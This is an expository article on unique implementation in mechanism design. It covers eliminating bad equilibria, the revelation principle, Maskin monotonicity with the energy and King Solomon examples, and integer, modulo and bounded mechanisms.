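# Unique implementation: designing incentives so that no bad equilibrium remains

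## Why one good equilibrium is not enough

Unique implementation is a topic in mechanism design, the part of economic theory that studies how to write rules for self-interested people who know things the rule-writer does not. Auctions, voting procedures, bonus schemes and deposit contracts are examples. Such rules often allow several stable patterns of behaviour, some of them bad. If depositors trust their bank, they leave their money in it and the bank survives. If the same depositors, under the same contract, expect one another to withdraw, each has reason to withdraw first, and the bank fails. Unique implementation means designing rules under which only the wanted behaviour is stable.

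### The basic terms

A mechanism is a set of rules that gives each agent a list of possible messages or actions and fixes an outcome for every combination of them. The party who chooses it is called the designer or, in the literature on contracts, the principal. The designer does not know some of the relevant facts that the agents know. *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Serrano, 2003) gives the example of a house renovation in which the owner and contractor both know how many days the plumber failed to turn up, but a court does not. Facts like these make up the state of the world. The designer wants to implement a social choice function, which specifies the desired outcome for each state. Because the designer cannot see the state, the agents' behaviour has to bring that outcome about.

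The owner and the contractor have complete information, which means they both know the state and know that they both know it. In an auction, each bidder knows only a private part of the state, such as what the painting is worth to them. Economists call this part the agent's type.

A strategy specifies which message an agent sends, given what the agent knows. A combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing strategy alone. This definition doesn't explain how agents come to expect one equilibrium rather than another. Dominance gives a firmer prediction. One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other agents do, and a sensible agent never uses the dominated one. Once these strategies are eliminated, others may become dominated in the smaller game, and the agents can eliminate those too. If this process, called iterated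 dominance, leaves one strategy for each agent, that combination is the only equilibrium.

A mechanism achieves partial implementation if at least one of its equilibria gives the desired outcome. *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002) describes a very easy way to do this when there are three or more agents with complete information. The designer asks each agent to report the whole state and ignores a single dissenter. Telling the truth is an equilibrium because no agent can change the outcome by deviating alone. Agreeing on any false report is also an equilibrium, for the same reason. This mechanism partially implements every social choice function, so partial implementation is a weak guarantee of the desired outcome.

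Full implementation requires that an equilibrium exist in every state and that every equilibrium give a wanted outcome. Eric Maskin showed in 1977 that not every goal can meet this standard in Nash equilibrium, because the social choice function must satisfy a condition now called Maskin monotonicity. Unique implementation, in the strict sense, leaves only the wanted equilibrium.

### Two liars and a third message

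In *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, Whitmeyer (2026) builds a small game in which the difference matters. Two agents each privately learn a number, drawn independently and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each reports a number to the designer, and the pair of reports is the outcome. Each agent gets 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one of them lies.

Each agent therefore wants to do whatever the other is doing. "Both tell the truth" and "both lie" are both equilibria, because an agent who deviates alone from either one drops from 0 to −1. There is also an equilibrium in which each agent lies half the time. The designer does care which one they play. Say she gets 10 when both are truthful, 4 when both lie and 1 when they differ. The half-and-half equilibrium then also gives her 4 on average (a quarter of 10, a quarter of 4 and half of 1). Whitmeyer chose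 the formula for the mismatch payoff so that she would get the same amount in both bad equilibria.

Now let each agent send a third message, C. Each agent's payoffs become:

| Own message | Other tells the truth | Other lies | Other sends C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Lie | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | −1/2 | +1 | −1/2 |

The bottom two rows show that C gives a higher payoff than a lie in every column, so both agents cross out lying. Once the middle column is gone, truth gives 0 against either remaining message while C gives −1/2, so both agents cross out C as well. Only truth remains, and the designer gets 10 for certain.

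The order of the steps matters because truth does not dominate C at the outset. Against a liar, C is the better reply, since it earns an agent 1 instead of 0. Adding C therefore ensures that both agents lying is no longer an equilibrium, even though neither agent sends C in equilibrium.

### The revelation principle and its converse

The standard method of mechanism design discards messages that nobody sends in equilibrium. It relies on the revelation principle, by which a direct mechanism, one in which agents report their types, can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism, with truthful reporting as an equilibrium. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to that year's economics prize, credits the first version of the principle to Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the most general one to Roger Myerson.

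The proof starts with an equilibrium of any mechanism, in which an agent of type t sends the message m(t). We can replace that mechanism with a direct one, which asks agents for their types and then carries out whatever the old rules prescribed for the corresponding messages. If an agent of type t could gain by claiming to be type t′, the same agent could have gained in the old mechanism by sending m(t′) instead of m(t), so the original messages would not have been an equilibrium. Telling the truth is therefore an equilibrium of the direct mechanism, and it leads to the same outcome as the original equilibrium. This means that a designer looking for the best achievable result only needs to search through direct mechanisms in which telling the truth is an equilibrium.

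However, the proof follows only one equilibrium and does not show what other equilibria the new mechanism may have. For example, nobody sends C in the only equilibrium of the three-message game, so the direct mechanism that copies this equilibrium omits C. This restores the original two-message game, including the liars' equilibrium.

Whitmeyer shows that no direct mechanism can avoid this. The designer gets 10 only if the outcome matches the agents' true numbers in all four possible cases. Each agent has two types and two reports, so each type must send a different report, and each of the four pairs of reports must produce the matching outcome. This leaves no spare report to serve as C. Every direct mechanism that can earn her 10 is therefore the two-message game, perhaps with its labels swapped, and has the same equilibria. Direct mechanisms that can earn her very close to 10 have equilibria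 very close to the bad ones.

Whitmeyer uses this to derive a converse to the revelation principle. Suppose the designer values a mechanism by summarizing the set of her possible equilibrium payoffs as one number. The number must lie between the worst payoff and the best, and must change only slightly when the set changes slightly. She is then sure to lose nothing in any environment by restricting herself to truthful direct mechanisms if and only if her number is always the best payoff in the set. In the example, a designer who expects the worst values the two-message game at 4, and one who takes the midpoint between the worst and best values it at 7. Both value the three-message game at 10, but would have missed it by following the revelation principle.

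The theorem covers every valuation rule other than full optimism because the example generalises. With more types, arranged in a circle, and lies that shift each report by a fixed number of places, Whitmeyer can build a direct mechanism whose equilibrium payoffs form any chosen finite set. The result holds even when types are independent and each agent cares only about the outcome and their own type. If the designer is unsure how likely each type is, she has to be optimistic about both the equilibrium and the probabilities, and even that is not always enough.

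Private information seems to make the demand so strict. Whitmeyer's *What it is to Obey* (2026) studies a designer who sends agents private recommendations instead of collecting reports, and who would like to consider only recommendations that the agents are willing to follow. This simplification again requires full optimism when agents have private information, but a designer who always assumes the worst can also use it when they have none.

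### Is the truth focal?

A designer has good reasons to doubt that agents will play the best equilibrium. Often the agents do better in another. In a uniform-price auction, where all winners pay the same price per unit, Robert Wilson found equilibria in which the bidders share out the goods at a very low price. Each bids aggressively for quantities smaller than the share it expects, which deters the others from trying to win more. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites Paul Klemperer's judgement that exactly this kind of tacit collusion has plagued real auctions, including Britain's electricity market. In elections, a bad equilibrium can exist even if nobody gains from it. If voters believe that a candidate has no chance, they vote for someone else to avoid wasting their votes, and the candidate loses as they expected.

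*Adversarial Elicitation* (2026) shows that when designers can only partly commit to their own rules, any mechanism that can reach the best payoff available under full commitment also has less favourable equilibria. These designers therefore cannot guarantee that payoff.

The usual defence of partial implementation is that people may settle on the truthful equilibrium because telling the truth is more conspicuous than any particular pattern of lies. Thomas Schelling called an equilibrium that stands out in this way a focal point. Serrano adds that this conspicuousness should make truthful equilibria easy to learn. The defence has some support from laboratory experiments reported in KAKEN, a Japanese database of research projects, in which the truthful equilibrium of a direct mechanism was salient among its several equilibria.

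The evidence on the other side is more detailed and comes from peer prediction, a method of paying people for reports that nobody can check, by comparing each report with what others report. The method's inventors argued that truth would be focal, because participants either can hardly communicate or have scruples about lying. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested this with online workers in *Trick or Treat*. Each player privately received one of two kinds of sweet, M&M's or gummy bears, then claimed to have one or the other. In the first version, three players played 20 rounds, and each player's pay depended on the claim of one other. Truth-telling by everyone was an equilibrium that paid each player about 0.91 a round. Another equilibrium, in which everyone always claimed M&M's whatever they held, paid each player 1.50. By the end, about 46 per cent of the games had settled on the M&M's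 equilibrium and about 5 per cent on the truthful one.

Higher pay for lying is not the only reason players fail to reach the truthful equilibrium. In another version of the game, unanimous claims earned only 0.15 and truthful ones about 0.50. Players avoided unanimity, but no game reached the truthful equilibrium. This result is discouraging for the approach in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016), which redesigns the payments so that the truthful equilibrium pays more than any other. When workers received a flat payment that involved no comparison between players, two thirds of them told the truth throughout.

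Gao and colleagues had, however, told their players that any claim was acceptable, which removes much of the moral pressure to be honest, and had shown them a running summary of the others' claims, which helps people to coordinate. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026) tested the effect of wording. Subjects played pairs of workers who could both gain, at an employer's expense, by acting as experts when they were beginners. With neutral labels on the messages, both workers chose the "expert" option in 60.8 per cent of cases. When they had to type out a statement about their own expertise, so that a beginner who cheated was plainly lying, the estimated rate of the workers' preferred equilibrium fell by 39 percentage points. People do seem drawn to the truth when a false message is an outright lie. Where messages are bids, quantities or button presses, there may be no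 truthful message for players to coordinate on.

### The price of removing an equilibrium

To ensure a unique equilibrium, a designer who will not rely on focal points must spend more money, use a more complex mechanism, or make stronger assumptions about what the agents know.

A designer can remove a bad equilibrium by paying more or by making the contract more complex. In 1984 Demski and Sappington studied a principal with two agents whose output was linked, and found that the best contracts had a second equilibrium, better for both agents and worse for the principal. They removed it by strengthening one agent's incentives until the intended choice was best for that agent whatever the other did, but the principal had to pay more. The scheme in *Stopping agents from "cheating"* (1988) avoids this expense. It offers one agent extra output options, which that agent can use to signal how far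 the other is cheating. The principal pays nothing more, but the contract is longer and harder to follow. Whitmeyer proves that a designer who can impose payments of any size can often do without extra messages. Complexity can also become excessive. Many general results on full implementation depend on "integer games", in which agents who fail to agree compete by naming numbers, and Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2014), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, count these among the devices that economists find unappealing.

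Of a design's requirements, its assumptions about what agents know are the easiest to overlook. Sometimes knowledge helps the designer. In *Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design* (2024), a signal about the other agents can give one agent the means and the motive to report a deception, although such information can also make truthful reporting harder to sustain. More often, the design needs the agents to be sure of something. In the three-message game, an agent tells the truth only after concluding that the other will not lie. If the other lies with probability p, the expected payoff is −p from telling the truth and −1/2 + 3p/2 from choosing C, so C is better once p exceeds one fifth. A modest doubt about the other agent's reasoning is therefore enough to upset the design, even though lying is dominated. Such doubts do occur. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of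 Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, tested a well-known mechanism in which agents move in turn. It failed to produce truth-telling in a substantial number of cases, even when the subjects had perfect information about the good they were trading. Many of the lies came from subjects with pessimistic beliefs.

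## Maskin monotonicity and Nash implementation

A goal must satisfy Maskin monotonicity to be fully implementable in Nash equilibrium. The condition concerns how the agents' ranking of a wanted outcome changes when the state of the world changes.

### The condition and why it is necessary

Take an outcome a, an agent i and a state θ. The lower contour set Lᵢ(a, θ) contains every outcome that i likes no better than a in that state, including a itself. If the set keeps all its members when the state changes to θ′, then a has not fallen in i's ranking relative to anything. Let F be a social choice rule, with F(θ) the set of wanted outcomes in state θ. F is Maskin monotonic if, for every a, θ and θ′:

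a ∈ F(θ) and Lᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every agent i together imply a ∈ F(θ′).

The designer may therefore drop a only if some agent likes a at least as much as some outcome b in θ but strictly prefers b to a in θ′. Economists call this a preference reversal.

Full implementation requires monotonicity. To see why, suppose a mechanism fully implements F, and a is wanted in θ. Then some combination of messages is a Nash equilibrium in θ and gives a. Any outcome that agent i can reach by changing only their own message must lie in Lᵢ(a, θ), or the agent would deviate. If every agent's lower contour set keeps its members when the state changes to θ′, these outcomes also lie in Lᵢ(a, θ′), so nobody wants to deviate and the messages are still an equilibrium that gives a. Since every equilibrium must give a wanted outcome, a must be wanted in θ′.

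In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design* (2007), Maskin gives an example of a goal that passes the test. An energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. They both know whether they are short-sighted or far-sighted, but the authority does not. The table lists their rankings of the fuels from best to worst.

| | Short-sighted | Far-sighted |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, gas, coal, oil |
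| Bob | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |
| Wanted outcome | oil | gas |

Simply asking for the state would not work. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states and Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so each would always give the report that favours their own fuel. But oil falls below coal and nuclear power in Alice's ranking when the consumers become far-sighted, and gas falls below the same two fuels in Bob's when they become short-sighted. The authority can exploit these reversals with a mechanism in which Alice picks a row and Bob picks a column:

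| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | oil | coal |
| Bottom | nuclear | gas |

When Alice and Bob are short-sighted, Bob does better with left whatever Alice does, and Alice then prefers top, which gives oil. When they are far-sighted, Alice does better with bottom whatever Bob does, and Bob then prefers right, which gives gas. Oil is not an equilibrium outcome in the far-sighted state because Alice would switch to nuclear power. She could also make that switch when short-sighted, but she then prefers oil.

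Suppose instead that Bob's ranking stayed the same and Alice only swapped coal and nuclear power at the bottom of hers. Oil would not fall in anyone's ranking, so no mechanism could give oil in one state and nuclear power in the other.

### King Solomon's problem

In the biblical story, two women, whom we will call Anna and Bess, each claim to be the mother of the same child. Both know who the mother is, but King Solomon does not. He wants to give the child to its mother, and threatens to cut it in two. The mother would rather see the child alive with the other woman than dead, while the impostor would rather see it cut in two than let the mother have it.

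| | If Anna is the mother | If Bess is the mother |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's ranking | child to Anna, child to Bess, cut | child to Anna, cut, child to Bess |
| Bess's ranking | child to Bess, cut, child to Anna | child to Bess, child to Anna, cut |

Solomon wants the mother to have the child. Anna ranks "child to Anna" first whether or not she is the mother. Bess ranks it last if she is the impostor, but above cutting the child if she is the mother. So when the state changes from Anna being the mother to Bess being the mother, "child to Anna" falls in neither woman's ranking. Monotonicity therefore requires that Solomon still want this outcome, but he now wants Bess to have the child. Serrano, who takes the example from Glazer and Ma (1989), concludes that no mechanism can implement Solomon's goal in Nash equilibrium.

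When Bess is the impostor, she prefers any other outcome to Anna getting the child. An equilibrium that gives Anna the child must therefore leave Bess no message that would change the outcome. If Bess is the mother and Anna sends the same message, Bess still cannot change the outcome.

Solomon succeeded by changing the rules during play. In Serrano's reconstruction, he asked both women who the mother was and threatened to cut the child if they disagreed. When the true mother gave in and named her rival, he gave her the child anyway. An impostor who had foreseen this would have given in too. A designer who must keep to announced rules can still let the agents move in stages. Moore and Repullo showed in *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (1988) that this can implement many goals that are not monotonic, even with two agents.

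### Maskin's theorem and the canonical mechanism

Monotonicity is necessary but not quite sufficient. Maskin added a condition called no veto power, which requires the rule to select any outcome that all the agents, or all but one, rank first. *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (Maskin, 1999) shows that with at least three agents, every social choice rule that satisfies both conditions has a mechanism that fully implements it. Maskin first circulated the result in 1977 with an incomplete proof, and other economists supplied complete proofs in the 1980s.

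The proof constructs a single "canonical" mechanism that works for all these social choice rules. In the version that Serrano presents, each agent announces an outcome, a state and a whole number, which may be zero. The designer then applies one of three rules:

- Agreement. If everyone announces the same outcome a, the same state θ and the number zero, and a is wanted in θ, the outcome is a.
- One dissenter. If all agents but one do this, the dissenter gets the outcome she announced, provided that she would like it no better than a if the state were θ. Otherwise the outcome is a.
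- Highest integer. In all other cases, the agent who announced the highest number gets the outcome he announced. A fixed order of the agents settles ties.

If everyone announces the true state and the same outcome wanted in that state, nobody gains by dissenting, because a dissenter can only get outcomes she likes no better than the announced one. Every wanted outcome is therefore an equilibrium outcome. The remaining step is to rule out equilibria with unwanted outcomes.

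The dissenter rule removes harmful agreements on a false state. Suppose the energy example has a third consumer, Carol, who ranks coal first, then oil, gas and nuclear power, in both states. Suppose also that the three are far-sighted but all announce "oil, short-sighted, zero". Alice can dissent by announcing nuclear power, and the rule lets her have it because a short-sighted Alice would like it less than oil. Since she is far-sighted, she prefers nuclear power to oil and dissents, so the false agreement is not an equilibrium. If the three really were short-sighted, Alice would not want nuclear power. She would like to switch to gas, but the rule does not allow that, because a short-sighted Alice prefers gas to oil.

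The same argument works in general. Suppose everyone announces θ and agrees on an outcome a when the true state is θ′. If a is also wanted in θ′, the lie does no harm. If it is not, monotonicity guarantees that some agent has a preference reversal, and that agent can profitably dissent. This is the only place where the proof needs monotonicity.

The integer rule eliminates bad equilibria in which the agents disagree. Once there is a dissenter, any of the other agents can announce a number higher than everyone else's, name a favourite outcome, and get it. If the messages already fall under the integer rule, every agent can do this. A disagreement can therefore be an equilibrium only if all the agents, or all but one, are already getting their favourite outcome, and the no-veto-power condition ensures that this outcome is wanted. Alice, Bob and Carol have three different favourites in each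 state, so no disagreement among them can be an equilibrium. Many economists dislike integer games such as this one, though Serrano defends the integer rule as a method of proof.

The no-veto-power condition always holds when the outcomes are divisions of goods among three or more people who each want more. No two of them can have the same favorite division, because they cannot both get the largest share. The condition can fail when the outcomes are candidates or policies. Suppose three voters rank four candidates under Borda's rule, which gives four points for a first place, three for a second, and so on. Two voters rank b first and a second, while the third ranks a first and b last. Candidate a wins by ten points to nine, although two of the three voters rank b first.

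A goal can be implementable without satisfying no veto power. Take the social choice rule that allows any outcome that every agent likes at least as much as the status quo. One agent can veto a change that everyone else ranks first, yet Maskin and Sjostrom show that a mechanism can implement this rule with three or more agents. Moore and Repullo gave the exact condition for implementability in *Nash Implementation* (1990). The main idea is to shorten the list of outcomes that a dissenter may claim. Suppose that in some state an unwanted outcome c is the dissenter's favourite on her list and everyone else's favourite. Claiming c would then be an equilibrium, so the designer has to remove c from the list. Roughly, a goal is implementable if the shortened lists still let someone object to every harmful agreement.

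### How much the condition rules out

Most familiar voting rules are not Maskin monotonic. Suppose seven voters choose by plurality, so the candidate with the most first places wins. Three voters rank a first; two rank b first, then c, then a; and the last two rank c first, then b, then a. Candidate a wins with three votes. If the last two voters now move b above c, b wins by four votes to three, although a has not fallen in anyone's ranking. Maskin and Sjostrom report that plurality rule, Borda's rule and Copeland's rule all violate monotonicity when there are three or more candidates. Settling for a mechanism that reaches only some of the tied winners does not solve the problem.

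The Muller–Satterthwaite theorem shows that looking for a better single-valued voting rule is futile. Suppose that agents may have any strict ranking of a finite set of at least three outcomes, and that a social choice function selects each outcome in some state. If the function is monotonic, it is dictatorial, meaning that it always selects one particular agent's favourite outcome.

To identify the dictator, Serrano starts with a state in which everyone ranks a first and b last, then raises b to the top of one agent's ranking after another. A monotonic function of this kind must select any outcome that everyone ranks first, so the choice starts as a and ends as b. Monotonicity allows the choice to change only when b overtakes a in somebody's ranking, and j denotes the agent for whom this happens when the choice changes.

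Serrano then keeps a at the top of j's ranking, lowers it to the bottom of everyone else's, and shows that the function still selects a. In the last step, only a and b swap places, so the function must select a or b. Every agent now ranks a third outcome, c, above b. If the function selected b, it would have to keep selecting b when c rose to the top of every ranking, since b would not have fallen relative to any outcome. But the function must select c when everyone ranks it first, so it must have selected a before c rose. From there, a cannot fall in anyone's ranking as long as j keeps it first, so by monotonicity the function selects a in every state in which j ranks it first. The same argument applies to every outcome, and j must be the same agent each time, because two agents could not both dictate when their favourites differed.

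The theorem does not apply when there are only two outcomes, and in that case majority rule with an odd number of voters is implementable. It also does not apply to social choice rules that allow several outcomes in a state. For instance, the weak Pareto rule allows every outcome unless another outcome is better for everyone. This rule satisfies both of Maskin's conditions in any environment, but it can allow a very large number of outcomes.

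Under Maskin's narrower king-maker rule, one agent names another as king, and the king chooses the outcome. With three or more agents, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the favourites of the agents other than the king-maker. The rule is efficient and has no fixed dictator. In *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026) find that if each agent's opponents act to maximise that agent's payoff instead of their own, no mechanism can implement either the king-maker rule or the weak Pareto rule in general.

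When the designer allows several outcomes, the agents may have trouble coordinating on one. Corchón (2007) points out in *The Theory of Implementation* that if a and b are both wanted and the agents disagree about which is better, they may randomise and end up with an outcome the designer does not want. Some reasonable goals also still violate monotonicity. Suppose the designer never wants an outcome if another would make someone better off and nobody worse off. When agents can have any preferences, including ties, this goal is incompatible with monotonicity. Take a state in which the agents have different favourites and a is wanted. Some agent must prefer another outcome, b. Now let everyone else become indifferent between a and b. Outcome a has fallen in nobody's ranking, so monotonicity requires it to stay wanted, although b is better for one agent and as good for the rest.

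Monotonicity is much easier to satisfy in economic settings, because the designer can rule out many preferences in advance. Suppose that a seller and a buyer trade a divisible good for money, and that the seller's marginal cost rises. The seller now prefers to sell slightly less for slightly less money, a change she would have rejected before. This kind of reversal occurs at every trade of a positive quantity, so monotonicity doesn't restrict how the desired trade varies with the seller's costs when the quantity is positive. The allocations that a competitive market would produce are also monotonic if everyone ends up with some of every good. With three or more agents, the no-veto-power condition holds automatically in these settings, so monotonicity is sufficient as well as necessary.

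Even there, a designer who dislikes market outcomes may be unable to exclude them. Corchón describes a theorem by Leonid Hurwicz about goals that leave nobody worse off than without trade and treat outcomes alike if everyone is indifferent between them. If such a goal is implementable, and the possible preferences include those in which people trade goods off at constant rates, it must allow every competitive outcome. To prove this, suppose x is a competitive outcome and everyone traded goods off at the market prices. Nobody could then gain from trade without someone else losing, so the designer would have to allow an outcome that everyone found as good as x, and therefore x itself. Returning to the true preferences does not lower x in anybody's ranking, so by monotonicity x must still be allowed.

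### Why two agents are harder

The dissenter rule does not work with two agents. If Alice announces one state and Bob another, the designer cannot tell which of them has deviated. Maskin notes in his Nobel lecture that a third agent solves this problem, because the designer can identify a deviator when the other two agree.

With only two agents, conflicting messages must lead to an outcome that deters either agent from deviating. Suppose the desired outcome is a in state θ and a′ in state θ′, and agent 1 sends the equilibrium message for θ while agent 2 sends the one for θ′. If the true state is θ′, agent 1 has deviated and must like the result no better than a′ in that state. If the true state is θ, agent 2 has deviated and must like the result no better than a in that state. In the energy example, the authority uses coal and nuclear power as deterrents. When Alice picks top and Bob picks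 right, the result is coal, which a far-sighted Alice likes less than gas and a short-sighted Bob likes less than oil.

Solomon has no such outcome. Suppose each woman sends the message for the state in which she is the mother. If Anna is the impostor, the result must be no better for her than "child to Bess", which she ranks last, so Bess must get the child. If Bess is the impostor, Anna must get the child by the same reasoning. The same messages cannot lead to both outcomes, so Solomon cannot achieve even partial implementation. Serrano's version of the story includes a fourth outcome, the death of everyone, which both women rank last in either state. If Solomon threatens this after conflicting reports, telling the truth becomes an equilibrium. But his goal is still not monotonic, so an unwanted equilibrium remains.

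The king-maker rule shows that an efficient, Nash-implementable rule need not be dictatorial when there are three agents. With two agents who may have any strict preferences, such a rule must be dictatorial, even if it allows several outcomes for the same preferences. Maskin and Sjostrom prove this by first showing that, for each outcome a, one of the agents can obtain a whatever the other does. Otherwise, some pair of messages would lead to another outcome x, and neither agent could reach a by deviating alone. If both agents ranked a first and x second, these messages would be an equilibrium even though x is inefficient. If agent 1 could always obtain a and agent 2 could always obtain a different outcome b, no equilibrium would exist when agent 1 ranked a first and agent 2 ranked b first. The same agent must therefore be able to obtain any outcome, which makes that agent a dictator.

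This matters because, as Moore and Repullo note, two-agent models are the leading case for contracts and bargaining. Their 1990 paper gives the exact condition for implementation with two agents, as does a 1991 paper by Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen. A simpler sufficient condition is that Maskin's two conditions hold and that there is an outcome both agents always consider the worst possible, such as each getting nothing. The designer can then impose that outcome whenever their reports conflict. But if the agents can renegotiate after a conflict, they have reason to agree on something else, so the threat no longer deters them.

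## Integer games and the finite mechanisms that replace them

Maskin's canonical mechanism uses an integer game to eliminate disagreements. When Alice, Bob and Carol compete in it for their different favourite fuels, the game has no equilibrium, because a loser could always have won by announcing a higher number. Randomising does not create an equilibrium, since each of them can pick a number so high that the others will almost never beat it, and they cannot all win almost every time.

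We learn little from this argument about what people would do. In an equilibrium everyone predicts the others correctly, so it shows only that the three consumers cannot all be right about who will win. Each may still expect to think of the highest number, and so have good reason to keep disagreeing. One of them will win, and the designer may not want the winner's favourite. Jackson (1992), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, calls this kind of construction "tail-chasing" and counts it as a questionable feature of many proofs.

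The canonical mechanism must also be modified to handle mixed equilibria, in which agents randomise. If the others randomise, Alice doesn't know whether they will agree, in which case the dissenter rule limits what she can claim, or disagree, in which case she can compete for her favourite outcome. She has to announce one outcome for both cases. Asking for her favourite may lose her a good outcome under the dissenter rule, so she may accept an unwanted outcome instead. In the modified version that Maskin and Sjostrom describe, each agent also submits a plan stating which permitted outcome to claim against each possible agreement. Announcing a huge number is then safe, and no unwanted equilibrium remains, pure or mixed. But this version still requires infinitely many numbers.

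### The modulo game

The modulo game is a finite substitute for the integer game. Each consumer picks 0, 1 or 2, and the designer divides the sum by three. Alice chooses the fuel if the remainder is 0, Bob if it is 1 and Carol if it is 2. If Alice picks 0 and the other two pick 1, Carol wins, but Alice could have won by picking 1 and Bob by picking 0. Any loser can always win by switching numbers, so the game has no equilibrium without randomising.

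The game does have a mixed equilibrium. *Mechanisms that Play a Game, not Toss a Coin* (2023) proves that if one agent picks a number uniformly at random, every remainder is equally likely whatever the others do. If all three consumers randomise this way, each wins a third of the time and nobody can improve their chances.

Replacing the integer game with the modulo game in the canonical mechanism can leave a bad equilibrium. For example, when the consumers are far-sighted, the energy authority wants gas, but one equilibrium never produces it. In this equilibrium, each consumer announces "far-sighted", a random number and their own favourite fuel, which is nuclear power for Alice, oil for Bob and coal for Carol. The agreement and dissenter rules apply only if at least two consumers announce the same fuel and that fuel is wanted in the state they announce. None of these fuels is wanted in the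 far-sighted state, so nobody can trigger the rules by changing only their own message.

Mixed equilibria matter even if people do not deliberately choose at random. *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2022) cites John Harsanyi's result that a mixed equilibrium can approximate what happens when agents make definite choices but are slightly unsure of one another's preferences. Each agent's choice then looks random to the others.

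### Bounded mechanisms

Jackson proposed a restriction, boundedness, that excludes endless chains of better messages. One message weakly dominates another if it never gives the agent a worse outcome and sometimes gives a better one. A mechanism is bounded if every weakly dominated message is dominated by some undominated message. All finite mechanisms are bounded, but an integer game is not, because for any number an agent announces, some higher number does better.

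Without this restriction, a theorist can prove almost anything about agents who merely avoid dominated messages. *Implementation in Undominated Strategies via Bounded Mechanisms* (Sen 2021) presents an example of Jackson's. Dora privately prefers either a or b, Evan always prefers a, and the designer wants to give Dora whichever she likes less. Asking Dora would not work, because she would lie. The table covers the case in which she prefers a, and shows part of an infinite mechanism that supposedly works.

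| Dora's message | Evan: "pass" | Evan: 1 | Evan: 2 | Evan: 3 | Evan: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pass" | b | a | a | a | a |
| 1 | a | a | b | b | b |
| 2 | a | a | a | b | b |
| 3 | a | a | a | a | b |

The rows and columns continue forever. Each of Dora's numbers is dominated by the next, which gives her a in one more column. No number dominates "pass", because far enough to the right "pass" gives her a and the number gives her b. So "pass" is her only undominated message. Further rows deal with the case in which she prefers b, and further columns make "pass" Evan's only undominated message too. Both pass, and Dora gets b. Yet if she expects Evan to pass, any number would get her a. Those numbers are excluded only because each has a better one after it.

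Jackson proved that, under a mild condition on preferences, unbounded mechanisms can implement every social choice rule in undominated strategies. Bounded mechanisms can implement far fewer. Suppose a bounded mechanism implements a rule, some combination of undominated messages leads to outcome a, and one agent's preferences then change. If her message is still undominated, the rule must still allow a. If it is now dominated, she has an undominated message that serves her at least as well, so the rule must allow some outcome that she likes at least as much as a. A social choice function must therefore be strategy-proof, meaning that no agent ever gains by pretending to have other preferences. If voters can rank three or more candidates in any strict order, and each candidate can win, only dictatorial functions are strategy-proof.

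Rules that allow several outcomes give the designer more freedom. Mukherjee, Muto and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation in undominated strategies by bounded mechanisms*, show that a bounded mechanism can implement the rule that allows every Pareto-efficient outcome, meaning every outcome where no agent can be made better off without making another worse off. Sen also describes a finite auction mechanism in which the winner pays either the second-price auction price or their full valuation. The seller is not guaranteed the higher price but never does worse than in a second-price auction.

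### A finite mechanism for Nash equilibrium

Finiteness also restricts Nash implementation. Chen and colleagues recount another of Jackson's examples, with two agents, two states and four outcomes:

| | State θ | State θ′ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's ranking | a, b, then c and d tied | a, b, then c and d tied |
| Agent 2's ranking | a, b, d, c | b, a, then c and d tied |
| Wanted outcome | a | c |

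This goal is Maskin monotonic. But suppose we take any finite mechanism with an equilibrium that gives a in state θ, and delete every message that leads to c or d whatever the other agent does. The smaller game is finite, so it has an equilibrium in state θ′, possibly a mixed one. That equilibrium must sometimes give a or b, because otherwise agent 2 could gain by switching to a message that does. Restoring the deleted messages gives neither agent a reason to deviate, since those messages lead only to outcomes that both agents rank last. The original mechanism therefore has an equilibrium in θ′ that sometimes gives a or b instead of c.

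Chen and colleagues prove that this problem disappears if the designer can use lotteries and transfers. With a finite number of states and complete information, a finite mechanism can implement a social choice function in Nash equilibrium, mixed equilibria included, if and only if the function is Maskin monotonic. The theorem holds even with two agents and does not require the no-veto-power condition. It assumes that agents judge lotteries by their expected payoff and that a given sum of money is worth the same to an agent whatever else happens.

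Each agent submits a self-report of their own preferences and a group report of everyone's preferences, including their own again. The designer draws two agents at random and treats one agent's group report as a claim about the state and the other's self-report as a possible challenge to that claim.

A justified challenge gives the challenger a "test allocation", much like the outcome that a lone dissenter can claim in the canonical mechanism. In the energy example with only Alice and Bob, suppose Bob states in his group report that both are short-sighted, while Alice states in her self-report that she is far-sighted. The authority can then offer her nuclear power instead of oil. If there is no suitable preference reversal, her self-report does not count as a challenge. When several test allocations are possible, the designer matches them to self-reports so that telling the truth is never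 worse than lying.

Agents can still lie when lying makes no difference to them. The designer therefore prepares a "dictator lottery" for each possible self-report, chosen so that agents strictly prefer the lottery that matches their true preferences. For Alice, the lottery could simply be gas if she reports being short-sighted and nuclear power if she reports being far-sighted. Every lottery also carries a charge that makes it worse than any ordinary outcome, so nobody wants to trigger one for its own sake.

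If the two agents' group reports agree and neither agent challenges, the designer implements the desired outcome for the reported state. If the group reports differ or there is a challenge, the designer runs one of the two agents' lotteries with a small probability and otherwise follows the challenge procedure. The lotteries always apply if the claim describes a combination of preferences that no state allows. Whenever a lottery might be used, a true self-report is strictly best. The probability is small enough that a justified challenge remains worthwhile.

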